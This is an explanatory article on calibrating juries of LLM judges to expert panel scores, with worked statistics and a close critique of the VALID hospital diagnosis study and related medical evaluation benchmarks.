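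**Matching distributions** sorts the juror's scores and the panel's scores separately, from lowest to highest, and pairs them by position. The juror's two lowest scores are both 1 and the panel's two lowest are 1 and 2, so a juror score of 1 becomes 1.5. Educational testers use this method, called equipercentile matching, to put different exams on one scale. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts it to LLM judges, with estimates that update as new scores arrive.

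Matching largely keeps the panel's spread. In the example, its calibrated scores run from 1.5 to 5, compared with 2.5 to 4.5 for isotonic regression. But matching ignores which juror and panel scores belong to the same output. If the juror had scored the outputs at random, matching would still spread the scores across the panel's range, whereas isotonic regression would flatten most of the curve towards the mean. Matching is therefore better suited to reproducing the overall distribution of scores than to estimating the panel's score for a particular output.

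For pass-or-fail judgments, the usual alternative is *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. The scikit-learn documentation recommends it for small samples, and for when the ranking must be kept exactly, because the curve is never flat.

### Corrections that use more than the score

All of these methods give two outputs the same calibrated score if the juror gave them the same raw score. Other methods can distinguish such outputs by using more information. *LLM-Rubric* (2024) asks a language model several questions about each text and trains a small neural network on the answer probabilities to predict how particular people would rate it. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (2025) fits regressions that predict human scores from an LLM judge's score and written explanation.

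Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, keep isotonic regression but add a stage before it:

1. Fit a smooth function that predicts the reference score from the judge's score and other features, such as the length of the response.
2. Rank the outputs by this prediction.
3. Fit an isotonic curve from the ranks to the reference scores.

The first stage can correct for a judge that favours long answers. If two answers both score 4 but long answers with a 4 tend to have lower reference scores, the longer answer gets a lower prediction and then a lower calibrated score. The last stage keeps the mean calibrated score equal to the mean reference score, whatever model the first stage uses. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, calibrated scores ranked the tested systems more accurately when length was added. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, so the experiments show that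 the method can bring a cheaper judge closer to a stronger one, but not how much it helps when human experts supply the scores.

The two-stage method does not guarantee that outputs keep the order of their raw scores. A long answer with a raw score of 4 may end up below a short one with a raw score of 3. The correction is meant to allow such reversals, but a poor first stage can also reverse outputs that the raw scores ranked correctly, which a single isotonic curve cannot do. Each additional feature also adds another relationship to estimate from the same expert scores.

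### What small samples do to the curve

Isotonic regression can fit noise in small samples. According to scikit-learn's documentation, it performs as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 examples, but can overfit with fewer. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) also cites evidence that isotonic regression overfits more than Platt scaling when data are scarce.

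Both warnings concern classifiers, which can give almost every example a different probability. The curve can then have hundreds of steps, some based on only a handful of examples. If a juror grades in whole numbers from 1 to 5, the curve has at most five different values. The order constraint also offers some protection against overfitting. Berta and colleagues compared isotonic regression with a method that sorted a classifier's probabilities into ever finer bins and corrected each bin separately. The unconstrained bins eventually overfitted the calibration sample, but the isotonic curve did not.

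A few hundred calibration outputs can be enough for a juror with a five-point scale, but only at the scores the juror gives often. Suppose the panel's scores for outputs with the same juror score have a standard deviation of 1. With 66 outputs at each juror score, or 330 in all, the standard error of each mean is 0.12 points. With only five outputs at a score, it is 0.45 points. The VALID jurors rarely gave a 5, so their curves were based on much less data at the top of the scale than in the middle.

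The 18-output example shows how much one score can matter. Suppose the panel had not scored the output it gave a 1. The panel's mean for juror score 3 would rise from 3.2 to 3.75, the means would already be in order, and the algorithm would pool no groups. The calibrated score for a 3 would then be 3.75 instead of 3.33. Model A, with its two 3s, would again beat model B, by 3.75 to 3.45.

Chance also tends to make the lowest calibrated score too low and the highest too high in small samples. If the lowest group's mean is too high by chance, it may exceed the next group's mean, and pooling will then lower it, but pooling cannot raise it if it is too low. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the highest group. This effect partly offsets the narrowing of the range, but it comes from noise, so it does not help to identify the best and worst outputs.

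The simplest way to detect these problems is to test the curve on outputs that were not used to fit it. Testing on the same outputs always shows an offset of zero and usually understates the error on new ones.

### When experts' scores do not rise with the jury's

Isotonic regression assumes that the panel's average never falls as the juror's score rises. A fall in the calibration sample may be due to chance. In the example, the means for juror scores 2 and 3 differ by 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.65, so there is no good evidence that the panel generally prefers outputs with the lower score. Pooling the two groups is then sensible, because an estimate from all nine outputs is more reliable than either mean alone.

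But the fall could also be real. A judge that rewards length might give 2s to short, correct answers and 3s to long answers with errors. If the true means were 3.5 and 3.2, a calibrated score of 3.33 would be too low on average for the 2s and too high for the 3s. These errors cancel in a sample with four 2s for every five 3s, but a model that receives only 3s would have a calibrated mean 0.13 points too high. More expert scores would not remove this error, because the method does not allow the curve to fall.

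Landesberg and Narayan treat the monotonic constraint as a deliberate choice that stabilises the curve and keeps a better raw score from lowering an output's calibrated score. Where the panel's scores really fall as the raw score rises, they recommend the two-stage method, whose first stage can fit both rises and falls. Plotting the panel's mean and standard error for each raw score before fitting is an easy way to see whether a fall is too large to be due to chance.

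If the panel's scores tend to fall as the juror's rise across the whole range, pooling continues until only one group is left, and every output gets the panel's overall mean. This is reasonable if the juror's scores are useless, but it discards useful information if the juror reliably ranks outputs in the reverse order.

### Mixed results in Jury-on-Demand

An appendix to *Who Judges the Judge?* describes an experiment that added isotonic regression to Jury-on-Demand, the system that chooses jurors separately for each output. The researchers fitted a curve for each of the ten judges on each dataset, retrained the classifiers that predict the judges' reliability, and assembled juries from the calibrated scores. They measured the results with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of outputs two graders put in the same order.

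After calibration, the jury's rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for the completeness of summaries and rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for the faithfulness of answers to retrieved documents. These changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the uncalibrated system. Rank correlation also does not measure whether calibration corrected the level of the scores.

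Calibration lowered the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single judge from 0.62 to 0.54 on one set of summaries, because it turned many of the model's 5s into 4s and so removed distinctions at the top of the scale. The correlation also fell slightly on the other two sets. Across all three sets together, however, it rose from 0.46 to 0.51, probably because each set had its own curve, which corrected the level of that set's scores relative to the others while adding ties within the set.

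After calibration, several judges had the same score for every item in a dataset, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation. On faithfulness, this happened to the small model Llama 3.2 3B on all three datasets, which is expected because its raw scores had almost no relation to the human ones. It also happened to Gemini 2.0 Flash on one of those datasets, although its raw scores had a correlation of 0.32 with the human ones. Pooling alone is unlikely to flatten the curve of a judge with that correlation. The examples in the appendix, such as 5s that became 4s, suggest that the researchers rounded the calibrated scores to whole numbers, which would merge values that the isotonic curve had kept apart.

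Jury-on-Demand may be especially sensitive to such flattened scores. It selects the jurors whose scores it predicts will be close to the human score, and a juror that gives every output the average score will often be close. The system could therefore select a juror that contributes nothing to the ranking, which may be one reason calibration did not help it more.

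## A hospital jury calibrated to physician panels

VALID compared AI diagnoses with those doctors recorded on the wards of Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital in Johannesburg. The comparison required scores for about 3,000 diagnoses, far more than specialists had time to give, so the researchers used a jury and calibrated it to a smaller set of specialists' scores. Bassett and colleagues report the medical results, and *Can LLMs Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tests the jury.

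### Cases, panels and jurors

The researchers collected the records of 539 patients discharged between March and October 2025, about 80% from internal medicine and 20% from paediatrics. Every record contained laboratory results and at least one other test, such as a scan. Specialist panels reviewed 300 of the cases. The researchers drew 139 of these at random, with some balancing across types of illness, and chose the other 161 because the AI models disagreed most with the ward's diagnosis. The reviewed cases therefore include a higher share of disputed diagnoses than the hospital's ordinary workload.

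Each panel had two senior specialists. They read the patient's file separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis, a differential diagnosis and the reasoning behind the diagnosis. They decided whether they agreed with the ward, then scored one diagnosis of the same patient by a randomly selected AI model from 1 to 5 on each of the four scales. On the safety scale, 1 means a very high risk of harm if doctors treat the patient according to that diagnosis, and 5 means minimal risk. In total, the panels scored 330 diagnoses for the calibration sample, 300 from 23 models and 30 from the ward.

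The jurors were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They scored nearly all of the same outputs, then 3,034 diagnoses from the ward and the ten models in the main comparison. Some of those models had no outputs in the calibration sample. The jurors did not know which model had made a diagnosis, and they did not have the patient's file. They could only compare a diagnosis with the panel's, whereas a panel that had read the file could accept a diagnosis that differed from its own but fitted the patient's results. This may be one reason the jurors were stricter.

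The two papers differ on whether the jurors saw the panel's reasoning as well as its diagnoses. Bassett and colleagues write that the jurors did not see the reasoning, while Rouillard and colleagues write that the reference in the prompt included it. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) submitted the newest account of the study, *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis*, to JMIR AI in August, but its abstract does not resolve the discrepancy.

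The jurors probably saw the reasoning. The reasoning scale measures how closely a model's explanation matches the panel's, and a juror could not judge that without reading both. Bassett and colleagues also write that a second set of human panels, which did receive the reasoning, worked under the conditions closest to the jury's.

The researchers tested the jury's 12 isotonic curves by five-fold cross-validation, using each fifth of the calibration sample, about 66 outputs, to test curves fitted on the other four fifths. They refitted the curves on the whole sample to produce the published scores of the ten models.

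The curves changed little from one fold to the next, which shows that they do not depend heavily on a few outputs. Rouillard and colleagues take this as a sign that the curves will generalise well, but some similarity is guaranteed because any two of the five fits share three quarters of their data. All the folds also come from the same hospital and mix of models, so cross-validation cannot show how the curves would perform at another hospital.

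### Agreement before calibration

The three jurors' offsets ranged from 0.66 points (o3 on safety) to 1.33 points (Gemini on the differential diagnosis). The mean of the three had offsets of 0.89 for diagnosis, 1.27 for the differential, 1.00 for reasoning and 0.93 for safety.

Averaging improved the ranking slightly. The jury's rank correlation with the panels was 0.68 for diagnosis, 0.66 for reasoning and 0.52 for the other two scales, in each case 0.02 or 0.03 above the best single juror's. On kappa, however, the jury did worse than every one of its members:

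| Grader | Diagnosis | Differential | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.476 | 0.268 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.487 | 0.293 | 0.423 | 0.329 |
| o3 | 0.541 | 0.285 | 0.514 | 0.399 |
| Mean of the three | 0.438 | 0.220 | 0.402 | 0.325 |

Averaging alone can't explain this if the weights are quadratic. For a grader's scores x and the panel's scores y, quadratic weighted kappa can be written as

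κ = 2 Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + offset²).

The mean of three jurors' scores has a covariance with the panel equal to the average of the jurors' covariances. Its variance and squared offset are no larger than the averages of the jurors' variances and squared offsets, and usually smaller. As long as the covariances are positive, the kappa of the exact mean is therefore at least as high as the lowest of the three jurors' kappas.

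Rounding is a likely explanation. Kappa is normally computed on categories, so a mean of 3.67 must be rounded to 3 or 4. If the software rounded every mean down, the jury would look about a third of a point stricter than it was, and its kappa would fall. The low figures are therefore weak evidence against averaging.

Judging by their errors, the second and third jurors added little independent information. For diagnosis, the variance of a single juror's errors averages about 1.25, and the variance of the jury's errors is about 1.08. The ratio of single-juror to jury variance gives an effective number of 1.15 votes, and the other three scales give between 1.1 and 1.2. These numbers probably understate the jurors' independence, because any mistake in a panel's score counts as an error for all three jurors.

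The best single juror, o3, was also closer to the panels' level than the jury was. Its RMSE was lower than that of the three jurors' mean on every scale except the differential, because the other two jurors were stricter. As with other juries, though, the researchers needed the panels' scores to find out which juror was best.

### What calibration changed

Calibration removed the offset on every scale and reduced the RMSE by 0.34 to 0.58 points. It left the rank correlations almost unchanged:

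| Measure for the jury | Diagnosis | Differential | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, raw | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Offset, calibrated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMSE, raw | 1.37 | 1.72 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| RMSE after adding the offset | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| RMSE, calibrated | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| Rank correlation, raw | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Rank correlation, calibrated | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
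| Kappa, raw | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Kappa, calibrated | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The fourth row is not in the paper but can be calculated from its published figures. Subtracting the squared offset from the mean squared error gives the mean squared error that would remain after a constant shift, and the row reports its square root. For diagnosis, 1.37² − 0.89² is 1.08, and its square root is 1.04.

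A constant shift would therefore have produced more than four fifths of the improvement in RMSE on every scale. The isotonic curves reduced RMSE by only a further 0.02 to 0.08 points, although the shape of a curve can matter more for comparing models or counting dangerous diagnoses than for the average error.

The researchers counted a change as statistically significant if it was at least twice the combined standard error. By that criterion, offset and RMSE changed significantly on all four scales. Kappa improved significantly on three scales but rose by only 0.03 on safety. For o3 alone, kappa fell by 0.06 to 0.08 on every scale except the differential, though not significantly.

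Errors for individual patients remain large after calibration. A calibrated safety score typically differs from the panel's by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale. If the rank correlation of 0.51 is close to the ordinary correlation, the calibrated scores explain only about a quarter of the variation in the panels' safety scores. For diagnosis, the figure is closer to 45%. The calibrated jury is therefore much better suited to estimating average scores over many diagnoses than to deciding whether a particular one is safe.

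### Ranking models and finding doubtful diagnoses

The panels had scored outputs from 23 models, but only five models had more than 20 scored outputs. Rouillard and colleagues compared the jury's ranking of eight diagnosing systems with the panels' ranking, using a composite score weighted 40% for diagnosis, 20% for differential and 40% for safety. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.78 before calibration and 0.82 after.

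The 0.04 increase in tau is too small to count as an improvement. Eight systems form 28 pairs, and reversing one pair changes tau by 2/28, or about 0.07, so the increase is equivalent to about half a pair. The lowest tau among the single jurors fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.79 after, or from two reversed pairs to three. Several of the systems also had nearly equal scores, so their order could easily have changed with a different sample of patients.

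The jurors agreed more closely with one another. Bassett and colleagues report that rank correlations between jurors had a median of 0.92 and a minimum of 0.89 across the ten models in the main study. All three jurors ranked GPT-5.1 first and the ward last. The ranking therefore depends less on the choice of juror, but all three could still share a preference.

The researchers also tested whether the jury could find ward diagnoses that were likely to be wrong. The jurors scored the AI models' diagnoses against the ward's diagnosis, so a low safety score meant that the models disagreed with the ward in ways that would matter for treatment. The panels disagreed with the ward on 137 of the 300 cases, and the probability of disagreement rose steadily as the jury's average safety score fell.

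This is a useful check because the panels formed their own diagnoses before they considered the ward's. It also needs no calibration, because a hospital that can review only 50 cases just needs to know which 50 to review. But 137 out of 300 is not an estimate of how often the ward is wrong, because the researchers used these same scores to select more than half of the cases.

### Dangerous diagnoses that the jury missed

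Average agreement is a poor measure of the errors that matter most for patients, so Rouillard and colleagues examined severe errors, in which a grader failed to recognise a serious risk that the panel had seen. They conclude that the jury made significantly fewer of these errors than the second human panels did.

The published percentages correspond to very small counts:

| Grader | Severe errors | Diagnoses at risk | Rate |
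|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 95 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 95 | 7.4% |
| o3 | 3 | 95 | 3.2% |
| Mean of the three | 4 | 95 | 4.2% |
| Second human panels | 2 | 12 | 16.7% |

The human rate is based on two errors, and one fewer would have made it 8.3%. The exact 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 12 is about 2% to 48%, which includes the rates of all three jurors. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the difference between the jury and the human panels when the two groups are treated as separate samples. These counts therefore do not establish that the jury misses fewer dangers.

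The jury's strictness also helped it on this measure. A grader that gave every diagnosis the lowest safety score would never miss a danger, though it would raise many false alarms. On safety, the raw jury scored 0.93 points below the first panels, while the second panels scored 0.10 below them. Calibration raises the jury's scores, so the calibrated jury would probably miss more dangers than the raw one at the same cut-off.

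Averaging also did not remove most of the jurors' errors. The three jurors made 15 severe errors on only eight diagnoses, and a majority of them were wrong on five of the eight. The mean of their scores was still wrong on four.

After reviewing the errors, the researchers suggested changes to the prompt. Jurors had to judge the risk of treatment from the diagnoses, the differential and the reasoning together, with no guidance on how to weight each. In one case, the standard diagnostic codes were too coarse to capture an important distinction. Adding the patient's age and other basic details might help in such cases.

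### Repeatability and vendor preference

Bassett and colleagues had each juror score the same three diagnoses 30 times to measure how much the scores vary by chance. The standard deviation of the repeated scores ranged from 0.10, for o3 on safety, to 0.54, for Gemini on the differential. Some of this variation comes from the whole-number scale. A juror whose assessment falls near 3.5 has to give a 3 or a 4, and some repeated runs split equally between the two.

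For the diagnosis score, the jurors' standard deviations were 0.47, 0.45 and 0.26. If their random variation is independent, the mean of the three has a standard deviation of about

√(0.47² + 0.45² + 0.26²) / 3 = 0.23.

Rerunning the jury would typically change one diagnosis's score by about a quarter of a point. This is small compared with the calibrated jury's error of 1.00, and it would almost disappear in an average over 300 diagnoses. But three diagnoses are too few to show how repeatability varies across illnesses.

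Rouillard and colleagues conclude that the jurors were more consistent than the human panels, but the two figures measure different things. The juror figure measures how much a model's scores vary when it scores the same output again, while the human figure measures the difference between two separate panels, neither of which scored any output twice. The nearest equivalent among the jurors would be the difference between two models, such as Opus and Gemini.

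At least one of the human figures also appears to be wrong. The table gives an average standard deviation of 0.28 between the two panels' safety scores, but the RMSE between the same scores is 1.9. Two scores on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4, so an RMSE of 1.9 requires an average difference of at least 0.9, and therefore an average standard deviation of at least 0.45.

The test for vendor preference is stronger because it uses thousands of scores. A regression estimated how much higher a juror scored diagnoses from its own vendor's models, after allowing for case difficulty and juror strictness. The estimates were 0.041 points for diagnosis, 0.003 for differential diagnosis, 0.024 for reasoning and 0.037 for safety.

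All four estimates are positive, and the confidence interval for diagnosis runs from 0.000 to 0.082, so a slight preference for models from a juror's own vendor remains possible. Only one juror in three shares a vendor with any given model, so even a preference of 0.082 would raise that model's mean by less than 0.03 points, and the jurors' shared strictness was more than 30 times as large.

### The comparison with a second human panel

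Rouillard and colleagues' strongest claim is that the calibrated jury matches or outperforms a second panel of specialists. They randomly selected 30 of the 300 AI diagnoses and had separate panels score them again. These second panels received the first panel's diagnoses and reasoning but not the patient's file. The researchers then treated the first panel's score as correct and measured how close the jury and the second panel came to it.

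To allow for chance, the researchers drew 1,000 samples with replacement from the 30 outputs and counted how often the jury did better. Two equally good graders should each do better in about half the samples.

| Share of samples in which the jury did better | Diagnosis | Differential | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, raw | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Offset, calibrated | 84.1% | 78.3% | 97.4% | 43.0% |
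| RMSE, raw | 73.2% | 56.5% | 93.6% | 88.5% |
| RMSE, calibrated | 94.7% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 94.7% |
| Rank correlation, raw | 75.9% | 85.7% | 99.7% | 90.4% |
| Rank correlation, calibrated | 77.2% | 84.1% | 99.5% | 88.3% |
| Kappa, raw | 39.1% | 66.7% | 86.9% | 60.5% |
| Kappa, calibrated | 48.8% | 78.4% | 99.8% | 58.0% |

The paper highlights results above 75%, a low threshold given that the usual 5% significance test corresponds to 97.5%. After calibration, only four of the 16 results reach 97.5%, and three of those concern reasoning.

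The calibration caused the reversal on offset. Before it, the second panels were almost always closer than the jury to the first panels' average. The researchers then fitted the jury's curves to the first panels' scores, which brought the jury's offset to zero, but they did not adjust the second panels' scores.

The comparison of RMSE is unfair in a less obvious way. Suppose two panels' scores have the same mean, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r. The RMSE between them is s√(2(1 − r)), because each panel's random errors add to the difference. A constant equal to the mean has an RMSE of s against either panel, so it matches the first panel better than the second panel does whenever r is below 0.5.

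The second panels' rank correlations with the first were 0.40 for diagnosis, 0.11 for the differential, 0.31 for reasoning and 0.29 for safety. All four are below 0.5, so a program that always gave the average score on each scale would be expected to have a lower RMSE than the second panels.

Calibration gives a grader the same advantage without improving how it ranks diagnoses. With a correlation r of 0.40 and a standard deviation s of 1.4 points, a second panel's RMSE would be 1.53 and the constant's would be 1.40. Calibrating the second panel's scores with a straight line would reduce its RMSE to s√(1 − r²), or 1.28. A calibrated jury that ranked diagnoses no better than the second panel would therefore have an RMSE a quarter of a point lower than the panel's uncalibrated scores.

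Rank correlation is the fairest of the four measures, because a grader gains almost nothing on it by matching the first panel's overall level or by moving its scores towards the average. The raw jury had a higher rank correlation than the second panels on all four scales, by 0.12 for diagnosis, 0.20 for safety, 0.31 for the differential and 0.40 for reasoning. Only the difference for reasoning is clearly larger than chance could produce with 30 outputs. The jury also agreed with each set of human panels better than the two sets agreed with each other, as would happen if its rankings contained less random error than either panel's.

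However, the second panels may have been less reliable than a typical panel. If two panels are equally reliable and their errors are independent, no grader's correlation with either can exceed the square root of the correlation between them. For diagnosis, the panels' correlation of 0.40 implies a maximum of 0.63, but the jury reached 0.68 on the full calibration sample. The jury also exceeded the maximum for the differential (0.52 against 0.34) and for reasoning (0.66 against 0.56).

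The true agreement between equally reliable panels is therefore probably higher than the agreement measured on these 30 outputs. The measured agreement may have been low by chance, or the second panels may have been less reliable than the first because they had no patient files. The jurors had no files either, so the test is a reasonable comparison of graders with the same information. It is much weaker evidence that the jury could replace specialists who have studied the patient's file.

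*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a better design for this kind of question. It compared both the jury and a single physician with the majority verdict of seven physicians, which is less affected by one person's mistakes than a single panel's score is. The researchers did not calibrate the jury to that verdict. The jury's kappa was 15 percentage points higher than the physician's (95% confidence interval −1 to 29). This showed that the jury was not worse than one physician by more than a margin set in advance, but not that it was better. A cheaper jury of three models also passed this non-inferiority test.

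In VALID, a single panel supplied the reference diagnosis and also scored each AI diagnosis, and its scores were treated as correct. When more senior panels re-examined 20 of the most disputed cases, they often agreed with the AI models rather than the first panel, so some of the jury's apparent errors may have been mistakes by the first panel.

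## What an expert panel's score can stand for

Calibration treats the panel's scores as correct. If the panel is lenient, the calibrated scores will be lenient too. How much this matters depends on what the calibrated score is supposed to estimate, and there are three candidates:

- **The panel's score** is the number that one particular panel gave an output, or would have given it.
- **The expert average** is the mean score that the output would get from many panels of similar experts.
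- **True quality** is the score that the output deserves, whatever experts think of it.

For some tasks, the expert average is hard to separate from true quality. A summary is confusing if nearly all readers find it confusing. But whether a patient has tuberculosis does not depend on what experts think, and every expert who reads the file could be wrong.

### What the curve estimates

For one output, let q be its true quality, c the error that experts share, and e the amount by which this panel departs from the expert average. The panel's score is then

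y = q + c + e,

and the expert average is q + c. An isotonic curve estimates the mean of y among outputs with the same raw score. If the panels are a fair sample of experts, e averages out to about zero over many outputs, so a calibrated score estimates the expert average for outputs with that raw score. It estimates true quality only if c also averages zero.

Suppose outputs with a raw score of 3 have an average true quality of 3.0, but experts overrate them by half a point. As the calibration sample grows, the calibrated score converges to 3.5. More expert scores make this estimate more precise but don't remove the half-point error.

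A mistake by one panel does much less harm. Rouillard and colleagues describe a VALID panel that gave a diagnosis a low safety score because it thought the model had missed tuberculosis, although the model had listed it. If the mistake lowered the diagnosis's score by three points, and a juror gave 66 diagnoses, including this one, the same raw score, the calibrated score for that group would fall by less than 0.05.

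Random panel errors also make a calibrated jury look less accurate than it is. When the jury and the panel err independently, the jury's mean squared error against the panel's scores equals its mean squared error against the expert average plus the variance of the panel's random error. Part of the calibrated VALID jury's typical error of 1.00 point on diagnosis therefore comes from the panels' random errors. Measuring how much requires several panels to score the same outputs.

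### How far two panels agreed

VALID has a little evidence of this kind from the 30 diagnoses that second panels rescored, but the 95% confidence intervals are wide:

| Second panels compared with first | Diagnosis | Differential | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Interval | 0.07 to 0.67 | −0.25 to 0.49 | −0.11 to 0.61 | −0.09 to 0.59 |
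| Points stricter | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Interval | −0.10 to 0.90 | −0.20 to 1.00 | 0.14 to 1.20 | −0.53 to 0.77 |

Three of the four correlations are compatible with anything from no agreement on rank order to fairly good agreement. The two sets of panels gave identical scores to 30% to 37% of the diagnoses, depending on the scale.

The second panels were stricter than the first on every scale, though only the difference on reasoning is larger than chance would easily explain. The raw jury was about one point stricter than the first panels on reasoning. If the second panels had set the standard, much of that gap would have disappeared, and calibration would have raised the jury's reasoning scores by much less.

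These figures give a rough idea of how much of the jury's error came from the panels. For diagnosis, the RMSE between the two sets of panels was 1.5 points. After removing the difference in their means, the variance of their disagreement is about 2.1. If both sets were equally reliable, one panel's share would be half of that, or 1.05. This is more than the calibrated jury's entire mean squared error of 1.00, which is another sign that these 30 diagnoses overstate how much equally reliable panels would disagree. If the RMSE were 1.16, the lower end of its interval, one panel's share would be 0.59, and the jury's typical distance from the expert average would be about 0.64 points.

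### The tie-breaker panels

Mistakes in the panels' diagnoses are more serious than inconsistent scoring. Each VALID juror received the panel's diagnosis as the correct answer, so if that diagnosis was wrong, a model that gave the right one would get low scores from both the panel and the jury. Their agreement would look like evidence that the jury was accurate, and calibration would not correct the error.

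Bassett and colleagues looked for such mistakes by asking the two most senior panels to diagnose 20 patients again, ten in internal medicine and ten in paediatrics. They chose cases in which the models had scored worst against the original panel's diagnosis. The senior panels saw the diagnoses from both the original panel and the models, and had to resolve the disagreement. The raw LLM jury then scored everyone against the senior panels' answers, using the composite of diagnosis, differential and safety.

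The original panels averaged 2.57 and the ward 2.25, while GPT-5.1 averaged 3.29 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.22. The paper reports in its text that nine of the ten models beat the panels, but gives the number as seven in the caption of its results table. The table's rows support nine, though one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.1, was ahead by only 0.03 points. When the researchers resampled the data, only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro beat the panels in more than 95% of the samples.

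Even a clear win on these cases would not show that the models diagnose better than the panels in general. In an invented example, a panel misdiagnoses 15 of 300 patients, and each of ten models misdiagnoses 45. The models mostly err on different patients, so only five patients get a wrong diagnosis from all ten. If the models are right wherever the panel is wrong, all ten disagree with the panel on 20 patients and are right about 15 of them. A tie-breaker on those 20 would favour the models by three to one, even though each model makes three times as many mistakes as the panel overall.

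Bassett and colleagues acknowledge that the selection makes the comparison only indicative. It also calls for caution because the senior panels could see the models' answers, so they did not work independently of the models. The nine models ahead of the panels also count as far fewer than nine separate confirmations, because the models' scores rise and fall together from case to case, with a typical rank correlation of about 0.59.

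The exercise gives good reason to think that some of the panels' diagnoses were wrong, but it can't show how many. That would take a fairly large random sample of cases. If the panels misdiagnosed 5% of patients, a sample of 20 would contain no errors 36% of the time.

### Testing a judge against human disagreement

When experts disagree this much, perfect agreement with one of them is an unreasonable demand. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues designed for this situation, checks whether a model matches a group of people about as well as one of its own members does. It works as follows:

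1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each output, measure how close the model's score and the left-out annotator's score are to the scores of everyone else.
3. Calculate how often the model is at least as close as the annotator, and how often the annotator is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
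5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three physicians score an output 3, 4 and 5, and a model scores it 3. Against the first two physicians, the model's RMSE is 0.71 and the third physician's is 1.58, so the model's score is closer to theirs on this output.

When the annotators are experts, Calderon and colleagues set a generous allowance of 0.2, so a model can pass even if its share is somewhat lower than the expert's.

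Calderon and colleagues prove that when the test measures closeness by RMSE, the ideal judge gives every output the mean of the expert annotators' scores. How high or low a judge scores outputs therefore matters as well as how it ranks them. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o mini succeeded against none of the three annotators without examples in its prompt, and against 77% of them on average with four worked examples. The researchers attribute such gains to the examples, which brought the models' scores closer to the human distribution. A jury that ranks outputs well but scores them a point too low could fail the test before calibration and pass it afterward.

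VALID could not have used this test, because the test requires at least three annotators and no diagnosis in the study had scores from more than two panels.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to data in which different people score different outputs. The test repeatedly draws three human scores per output, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much agreement within the group falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth, so if chance-corrected agreement among people is 0.60, it may fall no lower than 0.56. With step-by-step prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

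Passing Omar and colleagues' test means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. On the differential diagnosis, the weighted kappa between VALID's two sets of panels was 0.15. The two measures of agreement are not identical, but a jury that could replace a panel on that scale might not be measuring much. Omar and colleagues also warn that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with people.

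An expert average also depends on which experts it includes. On a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew from all the annotators, but only one of the four passed within every demographic group.

### Two medical juries

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for medical tasks, uses a jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each juror scores a response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the mean of all nine ratings. According to Reese and colleagues, this jury agreed with clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

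Suppose two clinicians' scores correlate at 0.5 because both reflect the expert average plus independent errors of the same size. Each clinician then correlates with the expert average at √0.5, or 0.71. If a jury correlates with each clinician at 0.6 and its errors are independent of theirs, its correlation with the expert average is 0.6/0.71, or 0.85. Its ranking of responses is therefore closer to that of experts in general than either clinician's is. These correlations don't show whether the jury's scores are too high or too low overall, or whether all the clinicians share a mistaken belief.

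A score's meaning also depends on how the researchers combine the ratings. Under *MedHELM*'s rule, a response that all three jurors rate 2 for accuracy and 5 for both completeness and clarity gets a 4.

Human raters agreed much more in Reese and colleagues' study of replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Two people each made 448 yes-or-no judgments, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus. The jury's kappa with that consensus was 0.74.

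The 0.80 is the kappa between two people who judged separately, and the 0.74 is the kappa between the jury and their joint answer, so the two figures don't show that the jury was nearly as good as a person. If the consensus went against each person in about half of their disagreements, each would have a kappa of about 0.90 with it. That figure overstates how well a person would do, because these two wrote the consensus themselves. A third person's kappa with the consensus would be a fairer comparison for the jury.

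The two raters also had no clinical training, although psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria. Their agreement shows that two people could apply the criteria consistently, but not whether clinicians would give the same answers. VALID's graders were highly qualified but agreed much less.

### Outputs with more than one defensible score

Some disagreement comes from how graders weight parts of an answer, not from mistakes. In one VALID case, the panel gave a low safety score because of errors in the differential diagnosis, while the jurors focused on the main diagnosis, which was correct. There was no guidance on how to weight the two, so both judgments were reasonable.

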